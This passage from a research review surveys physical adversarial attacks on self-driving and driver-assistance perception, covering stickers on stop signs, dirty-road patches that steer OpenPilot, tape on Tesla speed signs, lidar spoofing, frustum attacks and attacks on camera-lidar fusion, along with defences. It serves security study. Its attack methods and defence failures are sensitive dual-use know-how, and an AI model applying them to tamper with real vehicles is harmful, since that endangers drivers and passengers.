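where C is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, p is the probability of the label "stop sign", and D measures how much the altered sign changes the features in the network's inner layers. The constants α, β and c weight the three terms. Minimising the sum lowers C and p and raises D, so the pattern disturbs the detector's processing before the final output. This raised the average success rate against YOLO from 53% to 60%. Optimising against backgrounds where stop signs really stand, instead of random ones, had already raised it from 31% to 53%. For false signs, the team nested two patterns in one poster, one for short distances and one for long distances.

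The table gives the results by aim. Each figure is the share of video frames in which the attack worked.

| Aim | Study | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a stop sign | Eykholt and colleagues | Outdoor video from 9 metres, poster | 72.5% |
| Hide a stop sign | Eykholt and colleagues | Outdoor video from 9 metres, two stickers | 63.5% |
| Hide a stop sign | Zhao and colleagues | Car at 30 km/h, straight road and crossroads | 72% and 60% |
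| Change the label to "person" | Chen and colleagues | Car at 5 to 15 miles per hour | 47% |
| Change the label to "sports ball" | Chen and colleagues | Car at 5 to 15 miles per hour | 36% |
| Create a false stop sign | Eykholt and colleagues | Stickers on a wall and a cupboard, up to 3 metres | 25% to 79% |
| Create a false stop sign | Zhao and colleagues | Car at 30 km/h, straight road and crossroads | 76% and 78% |

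These results refute the strong form of Lu and colleagues' objection, since printed patterns can fool a full detector for most of an approach. They also weaken the argument that voting across frames would correct the errors. In outdoor tests against YOLO at distances beyond 10 metres, most of Zhao and colleagues' hiding patterns had a stretch of 100 consecutive frames, or about 3.3 seconds, in which the detector missed the sign at least 93% of the time, so a vote over those frames would give the wrong answer.

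Other parts of the objection were better supported. The detector often recognised the sign again as the car approached. Zhao and colleagues' hiding patterns worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in 70% at 10 to 15 metres. These figures include all frames, so some of the long-range misses may not be due to the patterns. Posters that created a false sign worked best close up. Range matters because a car can still stop in time if it detects the hidden sign early enough, as Wang and colleagues later showed in simulation.

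The attacks also looked stronger in laboratory tests than outdoors. One of Zhao and colleagues' patterns hid the sign from YOLO in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors. Taking the sign off its pole raised the outdoor figure to 76.6%, which suggests that the detector uses the pole to help detect the sign. Many experiments with a sign off its pole in a corridor may therefore overstate the danger.

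Most patterns worked much less well on detectors they were not designed for. Chen and colleagues showed seven other detectors 15 indoor photographs of their third sign, which was designed to be given any wrong label, and six of the detectors found a stop sign in every photograph. Eykholt and colleagues' two stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in only 18.9% of outdoor frames. Zhao and colleagues' patterns designed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other models in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, but in the same test those designed on YOLO mostly hid it in less than 20%. An attacker who does not know which detector a car uses could still succeed, but would find it hard to predict when.

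Patterns that work are also easy to see. When Chen and colleagues made their "person" sign subtler, its success rate over the 15 indoor positions fell from 87% to 13%. They noted that people would probably notice the stronger patterns but would still recognise the sign as a stop sign.

None of the detector studies made a detector mistake one road sign for another. The detectors were trained on images of everyday objects, so the false labels were persons, clocks and sports balls. Chen and colleagues doubted that a safety-critical system would use such a detector. The evidence that a stop sign can be misread as a speed limit sign comes from classifiers that receive a cropped image of the sign.

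*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raised a different objection, which applies however well the patterns work. Anyone can put a bag over a stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over, without knowing anything about neural networks. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions are missing a sign. A self-driving car must cope with all these cases, and a car that does so will also cope with an adversarial sticker. This is a strong argument about priorities, but it is less convincing for attacks that look like ordinary graffiti, because a bag over a sign is likely to attract attention sooner. The paper also questions whether resistance to small, imperceptible changes justifies worse recognition of ordinary signs.

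### Patches on the road surface

A car must follow its lane continuously, so an attack on lane detection can affect the steering directly. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied automated lane centring, the level 2 function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A network finds the lane lines in the camera image, and a controller computes a path between them and steers along it. Researchers at Tencent had already used white stickers to make a Tesla follow false lines on a road without markings. Sato and colleagues wanted to mislead lane centring on marked roads, where its designers expect it to work.

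The Dirty Road Patch resembles a stained repair to the road surface. It uses only shades of grey, leaves the real lane lines unchanged and is darker than them, so that people still see the correct lane.

A single misleading frame has almost no effect. The controller in Sato and colleagues' test system can change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25 degrees before the next camera frame arrives. At 45 miles per hour, that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. A car must move 0.735 metres to leave its lane on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road. The patch must therefore mislead the network in many consecutive frames, while every steering movement changes what the camera records next. The researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict its position after each movement, and generated the next camera image from that position.

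The team also needed a new loss. A lane network outputs curves, not a class score that an attack could lower, and an optimiser cannot trace a change in steering back through parts of the controller to individual pixels. The new loss measures how strongly the patch bends the detected lane to one side.

The attack targeted the lane-centring function of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It counted as successful only if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, drivers' average reaction time to a hazard. In 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the patch succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.9 seconds or less on average, so even an attentive driver would usually react too late. In a simulator, the car always hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck. The team also injected attack traces into a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials even though its automatic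 emergency braking was on.

These results measure the car's path, so they are more direct evidence about safety than the share of frames in which a detector misses a sign. The trials with the real car tested how it responds once the attack is under way, not whether a printed patch on a public road would start the attack. The attacker must also know the lane-centring software in detail and record the chosen stretch of road beforehand, and the method assumes that the victim drives at the speed limit with no vehicle close ahead.

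### Newer sign patterns and defences, 2024 to 2026

RP2 has remained a standard test for defences. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) proposes changing the signs so that networks can tell them apart more reliably under attack. A version of RP2 was the most effective of the four sticker and patch attacks it tested digitally. According to the paper, printing errors and camera noise would probably weaken the same attacks on a physical sign, so its accuracy figures should be a lower limit for the redesigned signs against those attacks.

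Eykholt and colleagues suggested in 2018 that an attack on the outline of a sign might work when poor light or distance hides finer details. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) also places its pattern along the edge of the sign, but to make it less conspicuous. A segmentation model, which assigns pixels to objects, traces the edge. A second network then generates a patch for that area that imitates natural textures, so it looks less like a sticker. The researchers tested the patches digitally on four sign-recognition networks they had full access to, and checked whether patches made for one network also worked on the others. They report that the method was more effective and less noticeable than three earlier attacks. They also printed samples and photographed them outdoors from several distances and angles. Like the original RP2 experiments, these tests covered sign recognition and not a car's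 response to the sign.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used printed RP2 patterns to test LAMDA, a defence that transfers knowledge from a vision-language model to a smaller sign classifier. The team stuck two printed bars on a real 35 speed-limit sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed the sign from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres and tested four classifiers of different design on the pictures. The classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases without the defence and in 12 of 16 with it.

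The attack thus still worked nine years after it was first published, including on newer kinds of network. But 16 readings of a single sign are a small sample, and even the longest distance was less than a third of the braking distance from 30 miles per hour. The team had also generated the bars using other, fixed models, and left tests of attackers with direct access to the defended network to future work. The improvement from 6 to 12 therefore applies to an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

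## Tests of altered signs and markings on production cars, 2019 to 2025

Manufacturers keep their cars' recognition software secret, so most attacks on production cars are black-box attacks. Researchers have tried these attacks mainly on driver-assistance systems. They can see what the dashboard shows and how the car moves, but they usually have to guess why.

### A false lane and a taped speed limit

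Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software 2018.6.1. The lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, had already broken into the Autopilot computer, so it could feed altered images to the lane-detection network and examine the results. The attacks that alter the road itself need no such access to the victim's car.

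The lab first tried to make a lane line disappear. Strong digital noise on the line removed it from the network's output, but weaker noise changed almost nothing. Patches around a real line also removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest patches that worked were conspicuous enough to alert a driver. The lab concluded that Tesla's lane detection was robust, and suspected that the training data contained many broken and partly covered lines.

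A network that is good at completing broken lines may also detect a line where none exists. Three small squares in a camera image were enough to produce a false lane with high confidence. The lab then put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. With Autosteer on, the car treated them as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. Steering seemed to depend on the camera's lane detection alone, so no other component rejected the false lane. The lab does not report the number of runs, so the test shows that the error can happen but not how often. *Too Good to Be Safe*, a later study of lane detection on a Model S, also found that very unobtrusive markings could create a false lane and mislead the car.

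In a statement published by Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. This argument depends on an attentive driver with enough time to react, so it does not apply to a car with nobody at the wheel. The road patches that Sato and colleagues later tested in simulation did not leave a driver enough time. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla had "seemingly" patched the flaws and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had praised the work. However, the updates Tesla described fixed a separate vulnerability that let the lab steer the car remotely, and Tesla mentioned no change in its reply about lanes.

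*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. Its altered speed limit signs, designed without access to the classifier, consistently fooled a car's system in real driving.

A better-known test followed seven months later. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work by the security company. The team first used stickers to fool its own webcam-based classifier, then tried four such stickers on a 35 mile-per-hour sign in front of a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X. Both cars used a camera system from the supplier Mobileye with its EyeQ3 chip. The display showed a limit of 85, and the error persisted as the researchers removed stickers one by one. Eventually, a single strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 was enough to cause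 the misreading.

The team also found that the misreading could affect the car's speed, because double-tapping a lever to engage cruise control made the car adopt the speed limit it had detected. In the test, the car began to accelerate towards 85, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. This seemed to work only on the first version of the cruise control, and only when the driver engaged it with the double tap.

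McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019, but neither announced plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye said that newer cameras handled such signs correctly, and a 2020 vehicle with the latest camera did pass the team's very limited test. Newer Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to recognise speed signs. Mobileye also argued that the same change could fool a human driver, and that autonomous cars would supplement the camera with other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*).

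Mobileye had a point about the tape, since many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. But a driver could also judge from the surroundings, and few would believe a limit of 85 on a 35 road. The strip makes a 3 look more like an 8, so its success is weak evidence that computed patterns transfer to commercial systems. The four-sticker version is better evidence, but it comes from one generation of one supplier's camera.

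### Three published attacks on four production cars

The group that had earlier measured stop-sign attacks in simulation ran the first broad test. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four cars of model years 2023 and 2024. By agreement with the manufacturers, they disclosed only that the four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

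The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already worked on models they were not designed for: the detector version of RP2, Zhao and colleagues' method, and a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues that had also fooled one unnamed production car. None of the code had been released, so the team rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. The team computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the patterns as stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mile-per-hour sign.

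The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 miles per hour, three times for every pattern. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one car that did both, which made five functions in total. Three attacks, each computed on two detectors, gave six patterns per function, or 30 combinations of pattern and function. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test.

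| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Car remembers a sign that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 miles per hour | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 miles per hour | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 miles per hour | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful patterns, one from RP2 and one from Zhao and colleagues' method, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. In the original papers, the attacks averaged 51.6% on unfamiliar models. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because the older one is mostly a share of video frames, while the new one is based on whole approaches to a sign.

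Published success rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%, but one of its patterns hid the sign from C2 every time. Jia and colleagues' method had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed in all ten combinations. An attacker who knew only the make of a car could not have predicted either result, although one with access to a C2 could have found the working patterns by trial and error.

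Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four of those brands. The tests measured what the cars displayed, so they do not show that C2 would have driven through a junction.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

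While looking for the cause of the many failures, the team discovered a design it calls spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed that position.

The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove the car past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

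This memory makes a real sign harder to hide, because the pattern must work whenever the system could detect and store the sign. It also makes a false sign easier to create, because the system needs to register it only once.

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose the camera records 60 frames on the way to a sign, one detection is enough to store it, and the result in each frame is independent of the others. A pattern that hides the sign in 95% of frames then succeeds over the whole approach with probability

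0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. A false sign that registers in only 5% of frames appears at least once with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. Judged frame by frame, the first attack looks nearly perfect and the second nearly useless, but over the whole approach their success rates are reversed.

Real frames are not independent, because two successive images of a sign are almost identical and a pattern that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. If each attack had the same result in all 60 frames, the hiding attack would succeed 95% of the time and the false-sign attack 5%. The true rates lie between these and the rates for independent frames.

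Wang and colleagues therefore use longer units than frames. Let d be the distance from which the detector normally recognises the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time in which the system can store a detection. The approach then contains d/(vt) opportunities to store the sign. Researchers usually measure success in n distance bands, so each band contains d/(nvt) of these opportunities. With hᵢ as the hiding attack's success rate per frame in band i, and aᵢ as the same rate for a false sign, the system-level rates are

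SysHA = ∏ hᵢ^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − aᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

where ∏ means the product over all bands. SysHA is the estimated chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach, and SysAA the chance that a false sign appears at least once. If both attacks have the same success rate in every band, SysAA can never be lower than SysHA, because hiding requires success at every opportunity and a false sign requires only one. The formulas still treat the opportunities as independent, which is a milder assumption than independent frames.

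The paper's largest gap between the two rates is close to the one in the illustration, although the underlying numbers differ. With five opportunities and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and a false sign succeeds 96.9% of the time, a difference of 93.8 percentage points. With two opportunities, the difference is 50 points.

The gap was smaller for real patterns. The team printed patterns for Zhao and colleagues' two kinds of attack, measured them outdoors on public detectors and applied the formulas to the results. On the detector the patterns were designed for, the system-level success rate was 45.1% for hiding a stop sign and 87.6% for creating a false one. On six other detectors, the rates averaged 12.4% and 64.2%. The hiding attack had looked stronger in both cases when success was counted per frame.

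For all three hiding attacks, the system-level rate was much lower than the average per frame:

| Hiding attack | Known detector, per frame | Known detector, system level | Six other detectors, per frame | Six other detectors, system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

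One range of distances where an attack is weak can account for most of the drop in its system-level success rate. RP2 hid the sign from the model it targeted in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Detecting the sign that late is good enough for a dashboard display but not for braking, because a car at 30 miles per hour needs around 15 metres to stop, and the distances where RP2 worked worst are all shorter than that. The low system-level rate therefore understates the danger to a car that brakes for signs automatically.

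Memory also doesn't fully explain the rooftop results, and the team calls it only a potential factor. C1 resisted all six patterns without remembering signs, and the only car that any pattern fooled was C2, which does remember them. Something else must have protected C1, perhaps a detector that differs more from the public ones. The low test speed may have mattered too. A car takes six times as long to reach the sign at 5 miles per hour as at 30, so by the paper's formula the system has six times as many chances to store it. Hiding a sign could therefore be easier in normal traffic than it was in these tests.

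Tests on production cars give some support to the prediction that showing a car a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025; T2I means "text-to-image") tested false signs on two commercial systems. The researchers drove each car past a sign ten times in each scenario and moved it away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed a false 5 kilometre-per-hour limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of all runs. The cars and patterns differed from those in the hiding tests, so memory may not explain all of the difference in results.

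### Evidence from public roads

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone maliciously altering a sign or road marking to deceive an automated car. The known cases are research demonstrations. An attack could go unnoticed, however, because a driver who sees a wrong speed limit on the dashboard would probably blame the software, and perhaps nobody would examine the sign. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research group, told Beene in 2020 that attackers were unlikely to try this before cars became truly autonomous. Robotaxis now carry passengers, but the tests on production cars described here all involved systems that assist a human driver.

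People also interfere with robotaxis by obstructing them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who stops Waymo cars by pulling in front of them, surrounds them with traffic cones and throws eggs at them. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports more than 30 incidents. The cones are real and the cars treat them as a barrier, as Waymo intended, so this would work just as well if the cars' perception were perfect.

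Accidental misreadings, such as those caused by a faded sign or an old line left after roadworks, are not attacks, but they can reveal weaknesses that an attacker might use.

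## Combining camera and lidar as a defence, from 2020

The attacks described so far mostly affect one sensor each. A sticker changes a sign's colours but hardly its shape, so the lidar records much the same points. A spoofing laser adds points to the lidar data but does not put a car into the camera image. An attacker who wants to deceive both sensors with these methods needs two devices and has to make their effects match in place and time.

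In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) set out the argument that had led several researchers to recommend fusion as a general defence. The argument is that as long as an attacker cannot attack every sensor at once, there is always some way of combining the data that uses an intact sensor to detect or prevent the attack.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose the camera software and the lidar software each miss 5% of obstacles. The chance that both miss the same obstacle is

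P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera misses)

If the errors are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. If some objects confuse both sensors, so that the lidar misses 90% of the obstacles the camera misses, the joint rate is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or 4.5%. This is 18 times as high, although each sensor alone may be as good as before. An attacker who can design such an object will also try to raise the camera's miss rate.

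The low joint rate also depends on software that accepts any object either sensor reports. If each sensor reports a false obstacle in 5% of scenes, such software reports at least one in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of scenes. The argument also shows only that a suitable way of combining the data exists. The software in a given car may combine the data differently, and it may not detect which sensor is under attack.

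### What fusion stopped

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether fusion stops ordinary lidar spoofing. They repeated the attack by Sun and colleagues, which copies the few lidar points of a partly hidden car to an empty place in front of the victim. They used between 10 and 200 false points.

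The attack's success rate was generally below 5% against three of the four camera-lidar models in this test, whereas lidar-only detectors had detected most of these false cars as real. The fourth model, EPNet, remained vulnerable, but its result is weak evidence about fusion in general, because nearly 40% of its detections on unaltered KITTI data were false.

Two of the resistant models, Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet, first find cars in the camera image and then search the lidar data in those directions. That helps explain the result, because false points in a direction where the image contains no car are unlikely to produce a detection. This is good evidence that fusion stops an attacker who ignores the camera.

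### One object that misleads both sensors

Cao and colleagues looked for a single object that both sensors would miss. An object's shape affects the pixels in an image as well as the points in a lidar scan, so they altered the shape of a traffic cone and left its colours alone. Their method minimises

E[ Lₐ(t(S′)) + λLᵣ(S′, S) ], with Δ(S′, S) ≤ ε

Here S is the original cone, S′ is the altered one, and t is a random rotation or shift. E is the average over t. Lₐ is the sum of the confidence scores that the camera and lidar networks give the object. Lᵣ penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print, and λ is the weight of Lᵣ. ε limits how far each corner of the digital surface may move.

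Lidar networks that compute their features cell by cell, as Apollo's does, made this optimisation difficult. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a tiny change of shape usually has no effect, which leaves the optimiser without a gradient to show which direction is better. Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a steep but smooth function. Their optimised cones succeeded in 100% of scenes, compared with 9% for cones produced by a genetic algorithm, which works without gradients, and 8% for random dents of similar size.

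The team attacked four pairs of camera and lidar networks from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. They digitally inserted objects into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, which they took as the braking distance from 25 miles per hour. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object. Attacks with cones and benches succeeded in every scene, and those with toy cars large enough for a child to sit in succeeded in 91% to 97%. The team moved no corner by more than 2 centimetres along any axis. With a limit of half a centimetre, the cone attack still succeeded in 76% of scenes. The 105 people surveyed generally thought the altered cone looked as innocent as an ordinary one.

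The test required both networks to miss the object. The result therefore holds for any rule that combines their two lists of detections, since no such rule can restore an object missing from both.

When a car with a real lidar drove around an altered, 3D-printed cube with 75-centimetre sides, Apollo's lidar network detected the cube in 1 of 108 scans. It detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The physical test with both sensors used a miniature road and an altered, 3D-printed cone at less than a sixth of full size. The camera and lidar networks both missed this cone at 18 of 20 positions, but they detected an ordinary cone at 19. In a simulator, a car controlled by Apollo and travelling at 30 kilometres per hour hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one every time.

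No test combined a full-size object, both sensors and a moving car. The attacker needs full knowledge of the networks. Toy cars designed for one pair of networks worked on the other pairs about 75% of the time, but some of these pairs had a network in common. Hitting an ordinary plastic cone does little harm, so the attack is dangerous mainly if the object is much heavier than it looks.

### Why a camera can add a weakness

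In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) changed the colours as well as the shape of an object meant to hide a car when placed on its roof. Their detector, MMF, merges camera and lidar features inside a network, whereas the pairs above combine finished detections. One design had to work on every vehicle in a dataset, so the attacker would not need to know the scene in advance. The object could extend up to 0.8 metres from its centre in each horizontal direction, which makes it conspicuous.

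The researchers rendered the object into KITTI and into XENITH, a dataset from self-driving cars in North American cities. To see which sensor was easier to exploit, they optimised separate versions through the lidar part of the network, through the camera part, and through both. Every version appeared in both the camera and lidar data. In the success rates below, an attack counts as successful if it hid the car or created a false object elsewhere.

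| Detector | Part of the network that guided the design | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Camera and lidar | None (random object) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera and lidar | Camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

Adding the camera made the detector much harder to attack through lidar. But it also exposed image features, which were far easier to corrupt, and attacking through them alone was almost as effective as attacking through both sensors. On KITTI, the best attack on the fused detector worked about as well as the attack on the lidar-only detector, and on XENITH it worked considerably better.

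The false objects often appeared far from the car carrying the rooftop object. The fusion step projects the lidar points onto the image to decide which image features belong to which points. A lidar point far down the road may land only a few pixels from the rooftop object and so receive some of the features it corrupted. Sensor timing adds to the error because a camera takes its picture in an instant, while a rotating lidar records continuously. The projection is therefore slightly misaligned for points recorded before or after the picture.

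The experiments used only recorded data, without reflections or shadows, and nobody built the object. The comparison between camera and lidar features is still informative because both were tested on the same object in the same scenes.

### False points in line with a real car

An attacker may be able to fool a system that combines camera and lidar without tampering with the camera. Hallyburton and colleagues designed the frustum attack to exploit the fact that a single camera cannot measure distance directly.

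Let X be a point's sideways position, Y its height and Z its distance, all relative to the camera, and let f be the camera's focal length in pixels. The point appears in the image at

u = fX/Z, v = fY/Z

If X, Y and Z all double, u and v stay the same. A car 1.8 metres wide and 25 metres away therefore fills the same width of the image as an object 2.3 metres wide and 32 metres away. The positions that project into the car's bounding box form a pyramid with its tip at the camera, or a frustum if the tip is cut off.

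The attack places false lidar points inside the frustum of a real car, nearer or further away than the car. The camera detects a vehicle in the same direction as the false points, so the data from the two sensors seem consistent and only the distance is wrong. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but nothing about the perception model.

In one example, a real car stood 25 metres away and returned 238 lidar points. Hallyburton and colleagues added 20 false points in a random pattern, centred 7 metres behind it. Frustum PointNet detected a car at the false points. It allows only one object in each frustum, so it missed the real car.

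The team then simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven models, three of them lidar-only. They varied the number of points from 2 to 200, and the position from 10 metres in front of the target car to 30 metres behind it. In all seven models, nearly every target car 15 to 40 metres away was "attackable", meaning that at least one combination of number and position created a false object. At 35 metres, some combination also hid about half the target cars from every model except EPNet. An attacker on the road cannot try every combination, so these figures are not success rates for a single attempt. Where the attack could work, the smallest number of points needed averaged below 20 for nearly all models and distances.

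The team also attacked over several frames to get past their tracker, which rejected any detection that differed too much from its prediction. In one scene, ten successive clusters of 65 points imitated a car accelerating towards the victim. The tracker accepted eight of them, and after two seconds it predicted a collision about a second later. In a motorway scene, five clusters over one second made the car in front seem to pull away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to speed up towards that car.

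The team tested Apollo, which fuses the detections of separate networks, by adding false points between the victim vehicle and a real car in recorded simulator data. Apollo braked hard in response. The researchers computed its commands offline and then replayed them in the simulator, so Apollo was not reacting to a live attack.

They also tested a physical VLP-16, the predictable lidar used in the earlier studies. They used a laser to place points behind a real car in the lidar's data and moved the points steadily nearer and further away. The target car moved in one version of the test, but the victim and the spoofing device always stood still.

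### Why the checks on lidar data failed

CARLO, one of the defences by Sun and colleagues, rejects a detected car if too many laser beams pass through it. When a false car is behind a real one, the real car blocks most of the beams, so few reach the area behind the false car and CARLO does not reject it.

Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt this and two other defences, and measured the share of successful frustum attacks that still worked with each defence in place. The share was 92% to 100% for CARLO, depending on the detector, and 90% for sequential view fusion with PointPillars. Shadow-Catcher, which examines the empty region behind each object, let through 58% to 91% of attacks on the four fusion models and also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. Its developers had reported better results, but with true object positions, which a car on the road would not have.

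All of these attacks placed the false points 5 to 16 metres behind the real car. Many beams would pass through a false car placed in front of the real one, so CARLO might detect more attacks of that kind.

An attacker can exploit CARLO to hide a real car by placing false points behind it. The points make the car look transparent, and CARLO may then reject it as false. With up to 200 points, this worked on as many as 40% of real cars 50 metres away. CARLO was also ineffective against false cars at 30 metres, because only a few beams cover an object that far away, which makes real and false cars harder to tell apart. An attacker could therefore start a false track at long range and bring it closer.

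### Attacks through the camera alone

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six fusion models with patches that only the camera could detect, leaving the lidar data unchanged. The camera seems an unpromising route for an attack, given the models' published scores on nuScenes. Five of them scored 0.58 to 0.69 with lidar alone and 0.65 to 0.70 with both sensors, while camera-only versions of three of these five scored only 0.23 to 0.36.

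A simplified fusion layer shows how the attack can nevertheless work. Let a be an image feature, b a lidar feature, and w₁ and w₂ their learned weights. The fused feature is

c = w₁a + w₂b

If a patch changes a by Δ, the fused feature becomes c + w₁Δ. The sum still includes the correct lidar feature, but that does not cancel the error. The size of the error depends on w₁ and on how much the attacker can change a. Later layers receive only the combined value.

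Cheng and colleagues looked for where each model was vulnerable by optimising a pattern over the whole image, together with a mask that sets how strongly the pattern applies at each point. The optimisation lowers detection scores while keeping the mask small, so the mask stays strong only where changes do the most damage. For four models, these areas were mainly on the objects themselves. For the two models called BEVFusion, one from MIT and one from Peking University, they also included the background.

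The team therefore tested two attacks, a patch on the road meant to hide anything near it and a patch on an object meant to hide only that object. The table shows mean average precision for the road patch and the target's detection score for the object patch.

| Fusion model | Road patch, before and after | Object patch, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
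| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |

The road patch had a large effect on the two BEVFusion models and almost none on the others, so its effect depends on how a model fuses its data. The object patch worked on all six models and pushed every average score below 0.3, the threshold for a valid detection. Lidar helped only a little, as the fusion models' scores fell by 79% on average, compared with 90% for a camera-only model in the same test.

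These results fit those of Tu and colleagues, even though lidar contributes more to accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues added random noise, noisy lidar data harmed the fusion models more than noisy images did. Random noise shows how much a model normally depends on a sensor, but an attacker looks for the most damaging change. Such a change to an image can cause severe errors even if the image contributes little to ordinary accuracy.

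The physical test was limited. The team photographed three pedestrians, with and without a printed patch, in positions that matched a recorded scene, and substituted the photographs for the front camera images in 30 frames. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The lidar data came from the original recording, which is reasonable because a flat patch barely changes the shape of the scene. However, the camera stood on a tripod and no car was driving. The method for designing the road patch also assumes that the targeted car is stationary, for instance at a junction.

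### Attacks on the combining step

Fusion works only if the software matches camera and lidar data from the same moment and the same part of the scene. This requires accurate timing and knowing exactly how the two sensors are positioned relative to each other. Fusing a car's position sensors has the same requirements.

The DejaVu attack delays one of the two data streams, so the software combines a current camera image with an old lidar scan, or the reverse. Both streams contain only genuine measurements. If the lidar completes ten scans a second and the attacker delays it by one scan, a car crossing the road at 15 metres per second appears in the lidar scan 1.5 metres from where the camera image shows it. The software may then match some of the car's lidar points with image features of the road, and some of the car's image features with lidar points on another object. A lidar-only detector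 would only report the car's position a tenth of a second late. Unlike the other attacks in this section, DejaVu requires a way to delay data inside the car.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose the opposite approach, in which the attacker feeds both sensors matching false data. An infrared projector would create the image of a car or pedestrian, and a second device would inject lidar points at the corresponding position. To align the image with the points, the attacker would have to estimate the relative position of the victim's camera and lidar, hit both sensors within tens of milliseconds of each other, and keep adjusting as the victim moves.

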